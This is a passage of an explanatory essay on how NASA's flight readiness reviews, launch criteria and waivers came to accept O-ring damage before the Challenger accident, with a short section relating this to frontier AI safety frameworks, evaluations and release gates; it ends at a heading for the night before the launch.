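# Flight readiness reviews, launch commit criteria and go/no-go decisions for AI deployment

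## How a shuttle was cleared for launch, and what the AI equivalent is

A go/no-go decision is the final choice about whether to start something that nobody can call back. The standard example is the launch of a crewed rocket. NASA spreads that decision over several weeks and many people. Some weeks before launch, it holds a flight readiness review, a formal meeting that draws on lower-level reviews, where it certifies that the vehicle and its teams are ready to fly. During the countdown, controllers compare conditions with the launch commit criteria, written limits on things like temperature and wind. Before launch, managers also ask each person responsible for a part of the vehicle to say "go" or "no-go".

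NASA had flight readiness reviews, launch commit criteria and go/no-go decisions in place on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch and its crew of seven died. The fullest account of how they worked is the official investigation's report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986). The commission concluded that NASA had followed its usual review procedures for that flight. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a comparable decision about whether to deploy each powerful model they finish, and since 2023 they have been publishing rules for making it. In both fields, much depends on who can stop a launch or deployment and on what happens when the written criteria do not settle the decision.

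Reviews, written limits and polls serve different purposes. At a review held weeks before launch, engineers present test results and the damage they found after earlier flights, and managers question them while there is still time to replace a part or run another test. A written limit needs no debate on launch day because people debated it when they chose the number, but it covers only the problems they thought of. The poll can catch the rest, but people have to express any doubt in a word or two during the countdown. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Presidential Commission, said that the question in the launch conferences he had attended was very simple, and that "maybe" was not an answer to it.

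### The vehicle and its ranks of authority

The shuttle had three main elements. The Orbiter was the winged craft that carried the crew. The External Tank fed propellant to the Orbiter's main engines. Two Solid Rocket Boosters added thrust at liftoff, then parachuted into the sea, where ships recovered them. Rockwell International built the Orbiter, and its Rocketdyne division built the main engines. Martin Marietta made the tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster motors. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA split supervision of these companies among its field centres. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the Orbiter. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the engines, the tank and the boosters. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled, checked and launched the shuttle.

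NASA had four levels of authority, numbered from the top. *Assessment of the NASA Flight Assurance Review Program* (Holmes and Pruitt, 1983), a study by the ARINC Research Corporation for the agency, describes the general scheme. An associate administrator at headquarters conducts a Level I review of the total system. Level II is a review of a programme by a centre's management, Level III a review of a project within that programme, and Level IV a review of a single item of hardware or software. In the shuttle programme of 1985, Level I was Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, and Level II was Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Johnson. The project managers were Level III, among them Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, and the contractors were Level IV.

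Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a launch decision went from him to Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects office, then to Aldrich, then to Moore. The centre directors were not part of this chain. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, took part in the readiness reviews and was senior to both Reinartz and Mulloy, but it was Reinartz who reported to Aldrich, and Lucas testified that he himself had never done so. A centre director could therefore know of a problem without being responsible for passing it up.

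NASA did not invent the arrangement for the shuttle. Its own Pre-Launch Activities Team, which examined the launch preparations after the accident and whose report the Presidential Commission printed as an appendix, called the process a derivative of the agency's history of crewed flight. By the early 1980s the flight readiness review was the last in a long series. Holmes and Pruitt read more than 70 documents from eight centres and headquarters, found similar reviews under varying names, and picked out six as the minimum that any project should pass:

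- a preliminary requirements review, to settle what the thing must do;
- a preliminary design review, to approve the basic approach;
- a critical design review, before manufacture;
- a preshipment review, when testing is complete;
- a design certification review, always at Level I, to certify the whole design for flight;
- the flight readiness review.

By the last review, the design already had its approvals, so the meeting dealt mainly with what had changed, such as new test data, a redesigned part or something odd on a recent flight. NASA's team called this the "delta" approach and recognized in hindsight that if the original engineering knowledge was poor, a review of changes might never reveal the fault.

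### From the contractor's signature to Level I

The table sets out the chain as it ran for mission 51-L, NASA's designation for Challenger's last flight.

| Step | With whom the decision rested | Mission 51-L |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the review | Associate Administrator (Level I) | 13 December 1985 |
| Contractor certification (Level IV) | An officer of each company | Thiokol signed on 9 January 1986 |
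| Project reviews (Level III) | Project managers, with the centre directors at Marshall and Kennedy | Marshall's booster boards met on 3, 8 and 13 January |
| Certification of Flight Readiness (Level II) | Programme manager at Johnson | Booster endorsement signed on 15 January |
| Flight readiness review (Level I) | Associate Administrator | 15 January |
| Meeting one day before launch | Mission Management Team | 25 January |
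| Countdown | Launch Director and Mission Management Team | Called off on 27 January, launched on 28 January |

Moore started the process with a message that set the dates of the Level I review and the steps before it. Managers at Kennedy, Johnson and Marshall then issued their own directives telling the Level III projects what to prepare.

First, each contractor held the internal readiness review that its contract required and certified in writing that its element of the shuttle was fit to fly. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for space booster programmes, signed for the booster motors. Every later certificate depended on these, so a contractor could in principle halt the process by declining to sign. A contractor's objections still carried weight after it had signed. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that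 he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objections.

At Level III the certificates reached NASA's project managers. The boosters went through an especially long review at this level, with up to five successive briefings at Marshall before anything went to headquarters, according to an appendix by the Presidential Commission. A "preboard" looked at the motor, the next board at the complete booster, and another at all of Marshall's shuttle projects together, before a final board reviewed the matter for the centre. Thiokol's staff gave much of the presentation at the lower boards. Mulloy himself presented the boosters at Level I, arguing for a contractor's case he had judged at a lower level, and what Moore heard about them depended heavily on which charts Mulloy chose to bring. At Kennedy, the Level III review covered the readiness of the launch site's own equipment and crews, and the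 centre's director chaired it.

Next came the Certification of Flight Readiness, which Aldrich's office managed at Level II. Each part of the programme certified that it had satisfactorily completed the manufacture, assembly, test and checkout of its element. The certification also included the contractor's assurance that design and performance were up to standard. For the boosters, Kilminster signed for the contractor, and Mulloy, the NASA manager who supervised it, signed the same sheet.

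The Level I review, which NASA staff called "the" flight readiness review, took place about two weeks before the planned launch. Moore chaired it, and NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the directors and project managers of the three centres, and senior contractor staff attended. The review could approve a launch conditionally. On 23 January Moore issued a directive stating that 51-L was ready to fly, pending the close of open work, a satisfactory countdown and the completion of the remaining action items, which were tasks assigned at the review. The Presidential Commission noted that a launch did not have to wait for an action item that managers had classed as outside the flight readiness review.

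Two and a half years before the accident, Holmes and Pruitt had examined the independence of reviews across NASA. They observed that most reviews were conducted by people directly associated with the item under review, and that the chairman generally belonged to the programme. They recommended an outside chairman and a board made up mostly of outsiders, and they warned against any climate that penalised people for bringing bad news. They also found no description of how an unresolved item moved up to a higher review, or of how senior boards learned that a lower board had closed an item. They inferred that a closed item went no further than the level that had closed it.

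These findings rest on limited evidence. Holmes and Pruitt spent three months reviewing documents, did not report sitting in on any meetings, and acknowledged that many of the documents referred to others they had not received. Some of the gaps they found may therefore have been in the documentation and not in practice. Their description of the chair does fit the shuttle, though. Moore headed the office whose vehicle he was certifying, and Aldrich and Mulloy managed what they endorsed.

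### The last 48 hours

Two days before launch, the Mission Management Team, a standing group led by Aldrich, took over responsibility for the shuttle's readiness and kept it until the crew had left the vehicle after landing. Its members stayed on call throughout. NASA gave the Launch Director at Kennedy and the Flight Director, who ran the mission after liftoff, guidelines and constraints to work within. Any problem these did not cover was to go to the team, but somebody had to raise it. The team could also recommend changes to launch rules, flight rules and equipment limits that managers had agreed earlier, as NASA's own investigators explained in the appendix that the Presidential Commission published.

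The team's scheduled meeting, known as L-1, took place one day before launch. Its members closed out leftover work and action items from the Level I review, discussed new or continuing anomalies, and heard the weather forecast for the launch site and for emergency landing sites around the world. NASA and contractor managers then signed off again. Officials at Levels I and II routinely encouraged people to report any new concern that arose between the review and launch, including after the L-1 meeting.

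During the countdown the Launch Director, James Thomas, worked from the launch commit criteria, while the Mission Management Team, Aldrich and Moore could all still stop or postpone the flight. Postponements were common and accepted. At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January the team called off that day's Challenger launch because of high crosswinds. Over the next half hour managers asked the appropriate personnel whether they could try again within 24 hours and what constraints they had. Nobody raised one about the boosters. The team met again at 2 p.m. with a forecast of severe cold, decided to continue the countdown, and asked its members to review the situation and call if they found a problem. Under this arrangement, a manager who received no calls would assume there was no problem.

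### Launch commit criteria

Thomas described the launch commit criteria to the Presidential Commission as "a controlling document that we use in most cases" to decide on a launch. Each criterion was either hard or advisory. If a hard criterion was not met, the launch could not proceed unless someone with the authority formally waived it. If an advisory criterion was not met, managers had to discuss the condition but could then go ahead.

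The launch commit criteria in force in January 1986 set a minimum temperature of 31 degrees Fahrenheit, just below freezing. Thomas, the Launch Director, testified that if the limit had been 53 degrees, as Thiokol's engineers wanted for the booster seals, he would not have launched in anything colder. He could have applied that limit by checking the temperature, without understanding rubber seals or taking a side among engineers.

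One advisory criterion set limits on the weather in the area where ships retrieved the boosters after they dropped away. On the night before Challenger's launch, the weather there was outside those limits. The ships had turned for shore in 50-knot winds, and at launch time they would be roughly 40 miles from where the boosters would fall. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich and told him that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and nose sections, and Aldrich decided to proceed. Mulloy later told the commissioners that the criterion was "an advisory call", not a hard limit, and that it was classed that way in the document itself. As an advisory criterion it worked, because it led the right two people to discuss a loss of equipment that posed no danger to the crew.

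Both examples concern quantities that had limits, but there was no limit for the temperature of the joints between booster segments. Allan McDonald, who directed the rocket motor project at Thiokol, had assumed that the launch commit criteria reflected the harshest conditions for which NASA and its contractors had qualified each element of the shuttle, so that taking any part outside its tested range would automatically violate one of them. In fact, the criteria were a list that people had compiled, and it could omit a condition. A controller could then find everything within limits while an engineer believed that the vehicle was far outside past experience. Anyone who objected to the launch on those grounds had to persuade others without a limit to cite.

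### Criticality, constraints and waivers

The programme kept a second set of records about parts that might fail. These records started from a rule in the shuttle's 1977 Level I requirements that every subsystem except the primary structure, heat shielding and pressure vessels had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end successfully if the subsystem suffered a failure. In practice, this usually means having a backup.

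Engineers graded hardware by what would happen if it failed. NASA defined Criticality 1R as any subsystem with "redundant hardware, total element failure of which could cause loss of life or vehicle". The R stands for redundancy, meaning that a second component takes over if the first fails. Failure of Criticality 1 hardware could cause the same losses, but that hardware had no backup. For each dangerous item, the Critical Items List recorded how it might fail, what would follow, and a "rationale for retention", the argument for keeping the item in the design anyway.

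The shuttle could fly with a Criticality 1 item, but because such an item broke the fail-safe rule, the programme needed a waiver, a signed decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. These waivers went up to Levels II and I. The Presidential Commission described a March 1983 waiver for the booster joints, which L. Michael Weeks signed at headquarters. After that, the single point of failure was a documented, accepted risk, and nobody had to accept it again for each flight.

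A launch constraint, by contrast, was a recorded bar to further flights because of a problem that had already occurred. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, every open problem with hardware of Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R counted as a constraint. The project could lift the constraint by resolving the problem and controlling its recurrence, or by giving sufficient reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the vehicle about to fly.

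Mulloy, who could waive constraints on the boosters, gave the commissioners a looser account. He said a constraint meant that the project had to address the problem at the flight readiness review, by presenting data on whether the latest observation was within its experience and whether earlier analysis still held. A recurring fault is a reason not to launch under the rule as written, but by Mulloy's account it may be a reason to launch if the damage looks familiar.

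The two kinds of waiver also differed in who had to approve them. Headquarters had to approve setting aside the fail-safe rule, but a launch constraint on the boosters could be waived with only the approval of the booster project's manager, who could also impose one. Under NASA's rules on problem reporting, launch constraints had to go to Level II, but the Presidential Commission found no system that required all levels of management to consider constraints and their waivers. Without such a system, some levels did not consider the constraint that Mulloy imposed in July 1985 over damage to the boosters' O-rings, the rubber seals in their joints.

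### Who had to prove what

The review process assumed that the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to fly, who had to show that the vehicle was ready. People at the contractors described this most clearly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that his company had "always been in the position of defending our position" that it was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, called this the usual position in a preflight discussion or a flight readiness review. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, recalled telling NASA on the morning of the Challenger launch that Rockwell could not prove it was safe, and added, "normally that's what we were asked to do."

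All three were speaking after the accident, and each had a reason to describe the final hours as a departure from good practice. But they came from two companies with different hardware and different concerns, and the procedure supports their accounts. It began with a contractor's written claim that its element was fit to fly, which each level then endorsed.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose engineers have no test data for the conditions expected tomorrow, and can't show whether a part will hold or fail. The launch waits if its advocates must prove that the part is safe, but goes ahead if objectors must prove that it is unsafe. No launch commit criterion fixed who carried this burden, and it could shift during a conversation without anybody signing a waiver. The commissioners criticised NASA because, on the morning of Challenger's launch, it appeared to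 require Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe.

### The terms used for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it through a long computation that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well at writing, programming and other tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training doesn't show developers everything the model can do, so they run structured tests called evaluations. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for instance, specialists write difficult questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or researchers measure whether novices get further with the model's help than without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that itself evaluates models, describes such tests as taking place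 during training, before release and afterwards. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on this testing and on deciding whether to continue. Many frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add protection. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The protections, called safeguards, are filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights. All twelve company policies that METR compared had safeguards for deployed models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers set thresholds in advance, like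 launch commit criteria, but a threshold is usually harder to apply than a temperature limit because somebody has to judge whether test results amount to, say, significant help for a novice.

A release gate is a decision point that a model must pass before wider use. A developer can set one gate before its own staff use the model, another before selected customers do, and a third before the public does. Use by staff, known as internal deployment, often starts well before any public release. During that time the model may already be writing the developer's software and running its experiments. A developer whose only gate comes before public release has therefore put a powerful system to work without first having to make a go/no-go decision.

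## How flight reviews came to accept O-ring damage, 1981 to January 1986

The failure that destroyed Challenger began in a joint of its right Solid Rocket Booster. Seals in the booster joints had been returning from flights with burn damage since November 1981. At first nobody raised the damage at the flight readiness reviews. Later the reviewers heard about it and accepted it. By December 1985, managers were describing a flight with burnt seals as free of anomalies, NASA's word for unexpected events. Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

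### The joint and its two seals

Thiokol packed the fuel for each booster into four steel cases, which workers at Kennedy stacked. The cases met at "field joints", where a tongue on the rim of one case fitted into a groove on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces. The primary O-ring had to hold back the gas, and the secondary was a backup. Putty shielded both from the burning fuel. A similar joint, also with two O-rings, attached the nozzle at the bottom of the motor.

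The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it before any hot gas touched the rubber. A 1977 test cast doubt on this, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report. Engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure and found that the two metal parts bent away from each other. The gap opened by as much as 0.052 inches, so the rubber had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to follow the metal. Thiokol did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the commission found no reply to them.

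Joint rotation also made the backup O-ring less reliable. NASA first classed the field joint as Criticality 1R, meaning it had a backup. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary O-ring could not be relied on once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure, and they moved the joint to Criticality 1. The nozzle joint stayed at 1R. Although NASA had officially accepted the risk of relying on a single seal in the field joint, Mulloy, Hardy and Glynn Lunney, who then ran the shuttle programme at Level II, all told the commissioners that they had still expected the backup to work unless the parts of a joint fitted together unusually badly. Most of the problem reports also continued to list the field joint as 1R.

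### What the reviews heard

Inspectors who took the recovered boosters apart found two kinds of damage. One was erosion, where hot gas had eaten away the O-ring's rubber, often after a jet came through a hole in the putty. The other was blow-by, where gas had passed the primary O-ring before it sealed and left soot behind it. Boisjoly considered blow-by much more serious because a ring that had not yet sealed burned away far faster.

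The table follows the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix that compares the inspection findings with the briefing charts. The table leaves out flights whose joints showed no problems and STS-4, whose boosters sank. Depths are in inches and refer to the primary O-ring unless noted.

| Flight | Damage | What Level I heard at its next review |
|---|---|---|
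| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint 0.053 | Nothing |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Heat marks in both nozzle joints | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | Erosion "acceptable", 0.090 at most |
| 41-C, April 1984 | Nozzle 0.034, heat marks in a field joint | Nothing |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint 0.028, nozzle 0.046 with the first blow-by | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Field joints 0.038 and 0.010, with the worst blow-by of any flight; blow-by in both nozzle joints | "Acceptable"; nothing about cold |
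| 51-D, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.068 and 0.011 | Nothing, at this or any later review |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, and 0.032 on the secondary | Nothing on 11 June; problem "closed" on 2 July |
| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzle up to 0.023, with blow-by | Nothing, at this or any later review |
| 51-F, July 1985 | Heat marks in one nozzle joint | No nozzle O-ring damage |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 and 0.030 | "Within experience base" |
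| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle 0.075; blow-by in two field joints | Nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Nozzle 0.039 and 0.017, with blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Field joint 0.004, nozzle 0.011, with blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The STS-2 erosion was the deepest found in a field joint before Challenger's last flight. Nobody raised it in the next round of reviews, although those reviews covered faults that were explicitly less critical. Marshall also did not give it a number in its problem-tracking system.

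The reviews first dealt with erosion in March 1984, after 41-B came back with damage in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and at a Marshall board on 8 March the word "acceptable" appeared on a chart for the first time. Later that month Level I agreed to fly 41-C "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It also gave Mulloy an action item to review the seals by 30 May 1984, but no launch had to wait for the review. Thiokol and Marshall gave their final response on 19 August 1985, when nine shuttle missions had flown since the review was assigned.

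Higher-level reviews also received less information. Flight 51-C lifted off with its O-rings at an estimated 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch to date. Hot gas had blackened the grease behind one primary O-ring over 110 degrees of its circumference and had heated the secondary. Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a full history of such damage, and in February 1985 Thiokol briefed Marshall in detail. Its engineers concluded that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the same thing could happen on the next flight. They called this "not desirable" but "acceptable". The analysis took 18 pages at one Marshall board. Mulloy cut it to a couple of charts for Level I, which listed limited exposure and redundancy as reasons to accept the risk and omitted temperature. NASA had by then classified the joint as non-redundant for two years.

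The O-ring damage from flight 61-B dropped out of the reviews within nine days. Marshall's booster board saw a chart of the damage on 2 December 1985. On 4 December the next board was told that the O-rings had performed within the experience base, and on 11 December Level I was told that the flight had had no anomalies.

The commission gave two accounts of what Level I heard about the damage on 61-A. The main report stated that nobody told Level I about it. The appendix quoted the chart that Mulloy showed Level I. That chart covered the nozzle erosion but not the gas that had got past two field-joint seals, so on either account Level I did not hear about the field joints.

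Thiokol followed up on the question of cold. Its engineers squeezed O-ring material between metal plates, then drew the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100 degrees the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Thiokol reported this to Marshall in August 1985, but nobody compared the results with the flight history until the Rogers Commission did so after the accident. The Commission found heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 degrees or below. These counts cover only the field joints. Nozzle seals also eroded on warm days, and the worst case, on 51-B, came at 75 degrees, which may have helped hide the pattern.

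### The margin argument

In March 1984 Thiokol and Marshall needed a reason to fly with seals that might burn. Calculations put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still held 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. The primary O-ring would therefore still seal if the calculated maximum was correct. The chart for Level I listed that maximum separately for the field joint and the nozzle joint, so managers were applying it to both.

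The reviews had compared a worst predicted erosion of 0.090 inches with the 0.095 inches a ring could lose and still seal, a margin of 0.005 inches, or between 5 and 6 percent. Mulloy testified to a much wider margin. By then Thiokol had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches gone, and the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, which he called a factor of two and a half. Alton Keel, who directed the commission's staff, reminded him that the reviews had relied on the earlier figures. Mulloy had compared the ring's strength with the worst damage so far, but a decision to launch depends on the worst damage that might happen next, and the reviews' figures left almost no margin for that.

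On 25 June 1985 Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion and had never sealed. Gas had reached the secondary O-ring and eroded it by 0.032 inches, but the secondary had held. The primary's erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum and well beyond the 0.095 inches in the test. It was also about two and a half times the maximum of 0.070 inches that Thiokol had predicted in a newer analysis of nozzle joints that February. The secondary's erosion was eight times the predicted maximum of 0.004 inches.

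Mulloy explained that 0.090 inches was the most a ring could lose if it sealed, and this ring had not sealed. That may be physically correct, but the rationale the commission quoted from the Level I chart did not include that condition, and the doubt was about whether the ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that a failed analysis of the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint. He answered that the two joints had been tested differently. Before each flight, technicians checked the O-rings for leaks by pumping air between them. Putty could hide a bad seal at the 100 pounds per square inch used on that nozzle, but at the 200 pounds already used on field joints, the air would blow through the putty and expose the bad seal.

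The project raised the leak-check pressure on all nozzle joints to 200 pounds and presented the problem to Level I as closed. But the air used in the check left holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them and burned the rings. As the pressure went from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle-seal damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, testified that the company had known about this. There was a case for the higher pressure, since a proven seal with some erosion is probably safer than an untested one, and other changes to the boosters may have contributed to the trend. Still, Moore left the July review believing that higher pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion. *The Silent Safety Program*, another chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, notes that technicians had by then used the higher pressure on four nozzle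 joints, and all four had eroded.

According to the same chapter, an overshoot like that of 51-B in a field joint would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, most of the thickness of the ring, in a joint without a dependable backup.

### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, added his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, to its report. In it he examined managers' claim that the 51-C damage showed a safety factor of three. They reasoned that the erosion had gone a third of the way to the centre of the ring, and that in a test a ring had failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the centre.

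A safety factor is spare strength that a designer includes for loads and flaws nobody can foresee. Feynman imagined a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The O-rings were not meant to erode either. Any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no grounds for thinking that the next flight couldn't do three times the damage.

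He also objected to how Thiokol predicted erosion. The model started from reasonable physics for the heat of a gas jet, but the jet's strength was unpredictable because it depended on the holes in the putty. The model then calculated the lost rubber with a formula fitted to data on a similar material, in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some of the data points were twice the fitted curve and others were half of it. If the 0.090-inch maximum was off by as much, the true figure could have been 0.18 inches, so a test at 0.095 inches was no reassurance.

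Feynman found the same slippage in the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with a rule that engineers could certify an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, and later counted only a complete fracture as a failure. The slippage was not inevitable, because Feynman saw no decline in the standards of the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. Its testers worked independently of the programmers and treated every late error as serious.

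The argument about margins reflected a disagreement about the chance of losing a shuttle. Feynman reported estimates from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher ones coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one vehicle. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature rocket might fail once in 50 flights, and that special care might reduce that to below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that they relied on engineering judgement instead of such figures.

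Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated 1 failure in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, estimated 1 in 10,000. Feynman's own figure, on the order of 1 percent, was also a rough judgement. Management's figure is harder to defend, because if it had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000.

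### Six waivers and a closed file

The damage on 51-B led Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee to place a launch constraint in July 1985 on the next flight, 51-F, and all later flights. Mulloy then waived it on his own authority for six launches in a row: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C.

According to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Moore at Level I, Aldrich at Level II and Thomas, the Launch Director, knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. The project had broken the rule requiring it to report constraints to Level II. Thiokol's witnesses also denied knowing of a constraint, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

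Headquarters knew about the damage. Moore had heard about the 51-B erosion on 2 July, and on 19 August Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a long briefing on every case to date. They described the lack of a good backup in the field joint as "most critical" but still concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, which launched eight days later. But senior managers never learned that the project had formally classed the problem as a reason not to launch. If they had known, Moore or Aldrich might have asked why it kept being waived.

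The constraint also covered the less dangerous nozzle joint, which officially had a backup, but not the field joint, which did not. When Ride asked Mulloy why, he said he had not really thought about it before, and suggested that the primary O-ring in the field joints, though eroded, had always sealed.

Nobody flagged even the constraint at the reviews for Challenger's flight, 51-L. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and on 10 December Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problems, though its own task force was still looking for a solution. Asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor at Marshall, testified that they had rejected the request but staff had then mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, which was why nobody flagged it at the reviews. The dates only partly support this explanation. Staff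 logged Thiokol's request on 18 December, before the reviews, but the entry "problem is considered closed" is dated 23 January, eight days after the Level I review. Mulloy maintained that the constraint still applied to Challenger and that he had waived it, but the commission found no record of a waiver for that flight.

The project defined an anomaly by comparison with earlier flights, and reviewers followed up damage that fell outside that experience. Each shuttle that landed safely added its damage to that experience, so erosion had stopped counting as an anomaly. Once earlier flights included a ring that had lost 0.171 inches, the 0.075 inches lost on 61-A looked unremarkable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this sort of gradual redefinition "the normalization of deviance", a phrase discussed in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

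Few people outside the project were in a position to notice. In 1983 Level II had stopped requiring the projects to report most safety problems and trends, to streamline the system for routine operations. The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems in 1984 and 1985 went to Level II management. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of quality, said afterwards that the problem would have been obvious to anyone who had assembled the O-ring data properly.

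Some of Thiokol's engineers objected before the argument on the eve of the launch. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the result could be loss of life. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were holding up the seal task force. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told his colleagues on the task force.

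### Pressure from the schedule

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in July 1982, after four test flights, and President Reagan made it the country's main launch vehicle for military and civilian use. Under one early plan, the shuttle would have flown every week. By 1985, NASA's target was 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the launch dates given by the Presidential Commission, NASA flew two missions in 1981, three in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. It had scheduled 15 for 1986.

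The Rogers Commission's *Pressures on the System* documents that nine flights a year was already more than NASA could comfortably support. Crews trained in two outdated simulators that could handle 12 to 15 flights a year at most, and late cargo changes cut into their training time. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that for some flights planned for 1986, somebody would have had to demand a delay because the crew was not ready. Budget cuts had slowed the purchase of spare parts, and NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 it needed. Technicians took 45 parts from other orbiters to get Challenger ready for 51-L. Some contract staff at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week or more. Investigators named fatigue as a major factor in a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before an attempted launch of 61-C on 6 January 1986.

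All this shows strain, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted O-ring damage to keep to the schedule. All the key participants in the decision to launch 51-L testified under oath that nobody outside NASA had pressured them, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had. The flight rate also can't explain the silence about STS-2, since NASA was then flying only every few months. The commission did conclude, in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, that reliance on the shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on the agency to fly more often.

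The launch schedule affected the handling of seal damage most clearly through the timing of inspections. Flight 51-B launched on 29 April 1985, but nobody opened its damaged nozzle joint until 25 June, after NASA had held the Level I review for 51-G and launched it. Similarly, when Level I met on 15 January 1986 to certify Challenger, 61-C was still in orbit and its boosters were not yet available for inspection, so Mulloy's statement "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" could not have been based on an examination of the joints. Inspectors finished examining them on 19 January and found erosion in a field joint and damage in both nozzle joints. Nobody had entered these findings in Marshall's problem-tracking system when Challenger launched nine days later.

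## The night before the Challenger launch, 27 to 28 January 1986

At about 1 p.m. on 27 January, soon after NASA had called off that day's launch, Lawrence Wear asked a Thiokol manager whether the cold forecast for the next morning worried the company. Wear ran the booster motor project at NASA's Marshall center, and he remembered what Thiokol's engineers had said about low temperatures after flight 51-C a year earlier. The question reached Utah, and at about 2:30 p.m. Robert Ebeling called the engineers together. Within an hour they had agreed that the seals would be far colder than on any earlier flight, and colder than anyone had qualified them for.

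In the 21 hours before NASA launched Challenger, one contractor advised against launching and then withdrew its advice, and a second said it could not assure safety. Most of what is known about those hours comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission, given after seven people had died. The witnesses disagreed more about what people's words meant than about which words they used.

### The recommendation not to launch

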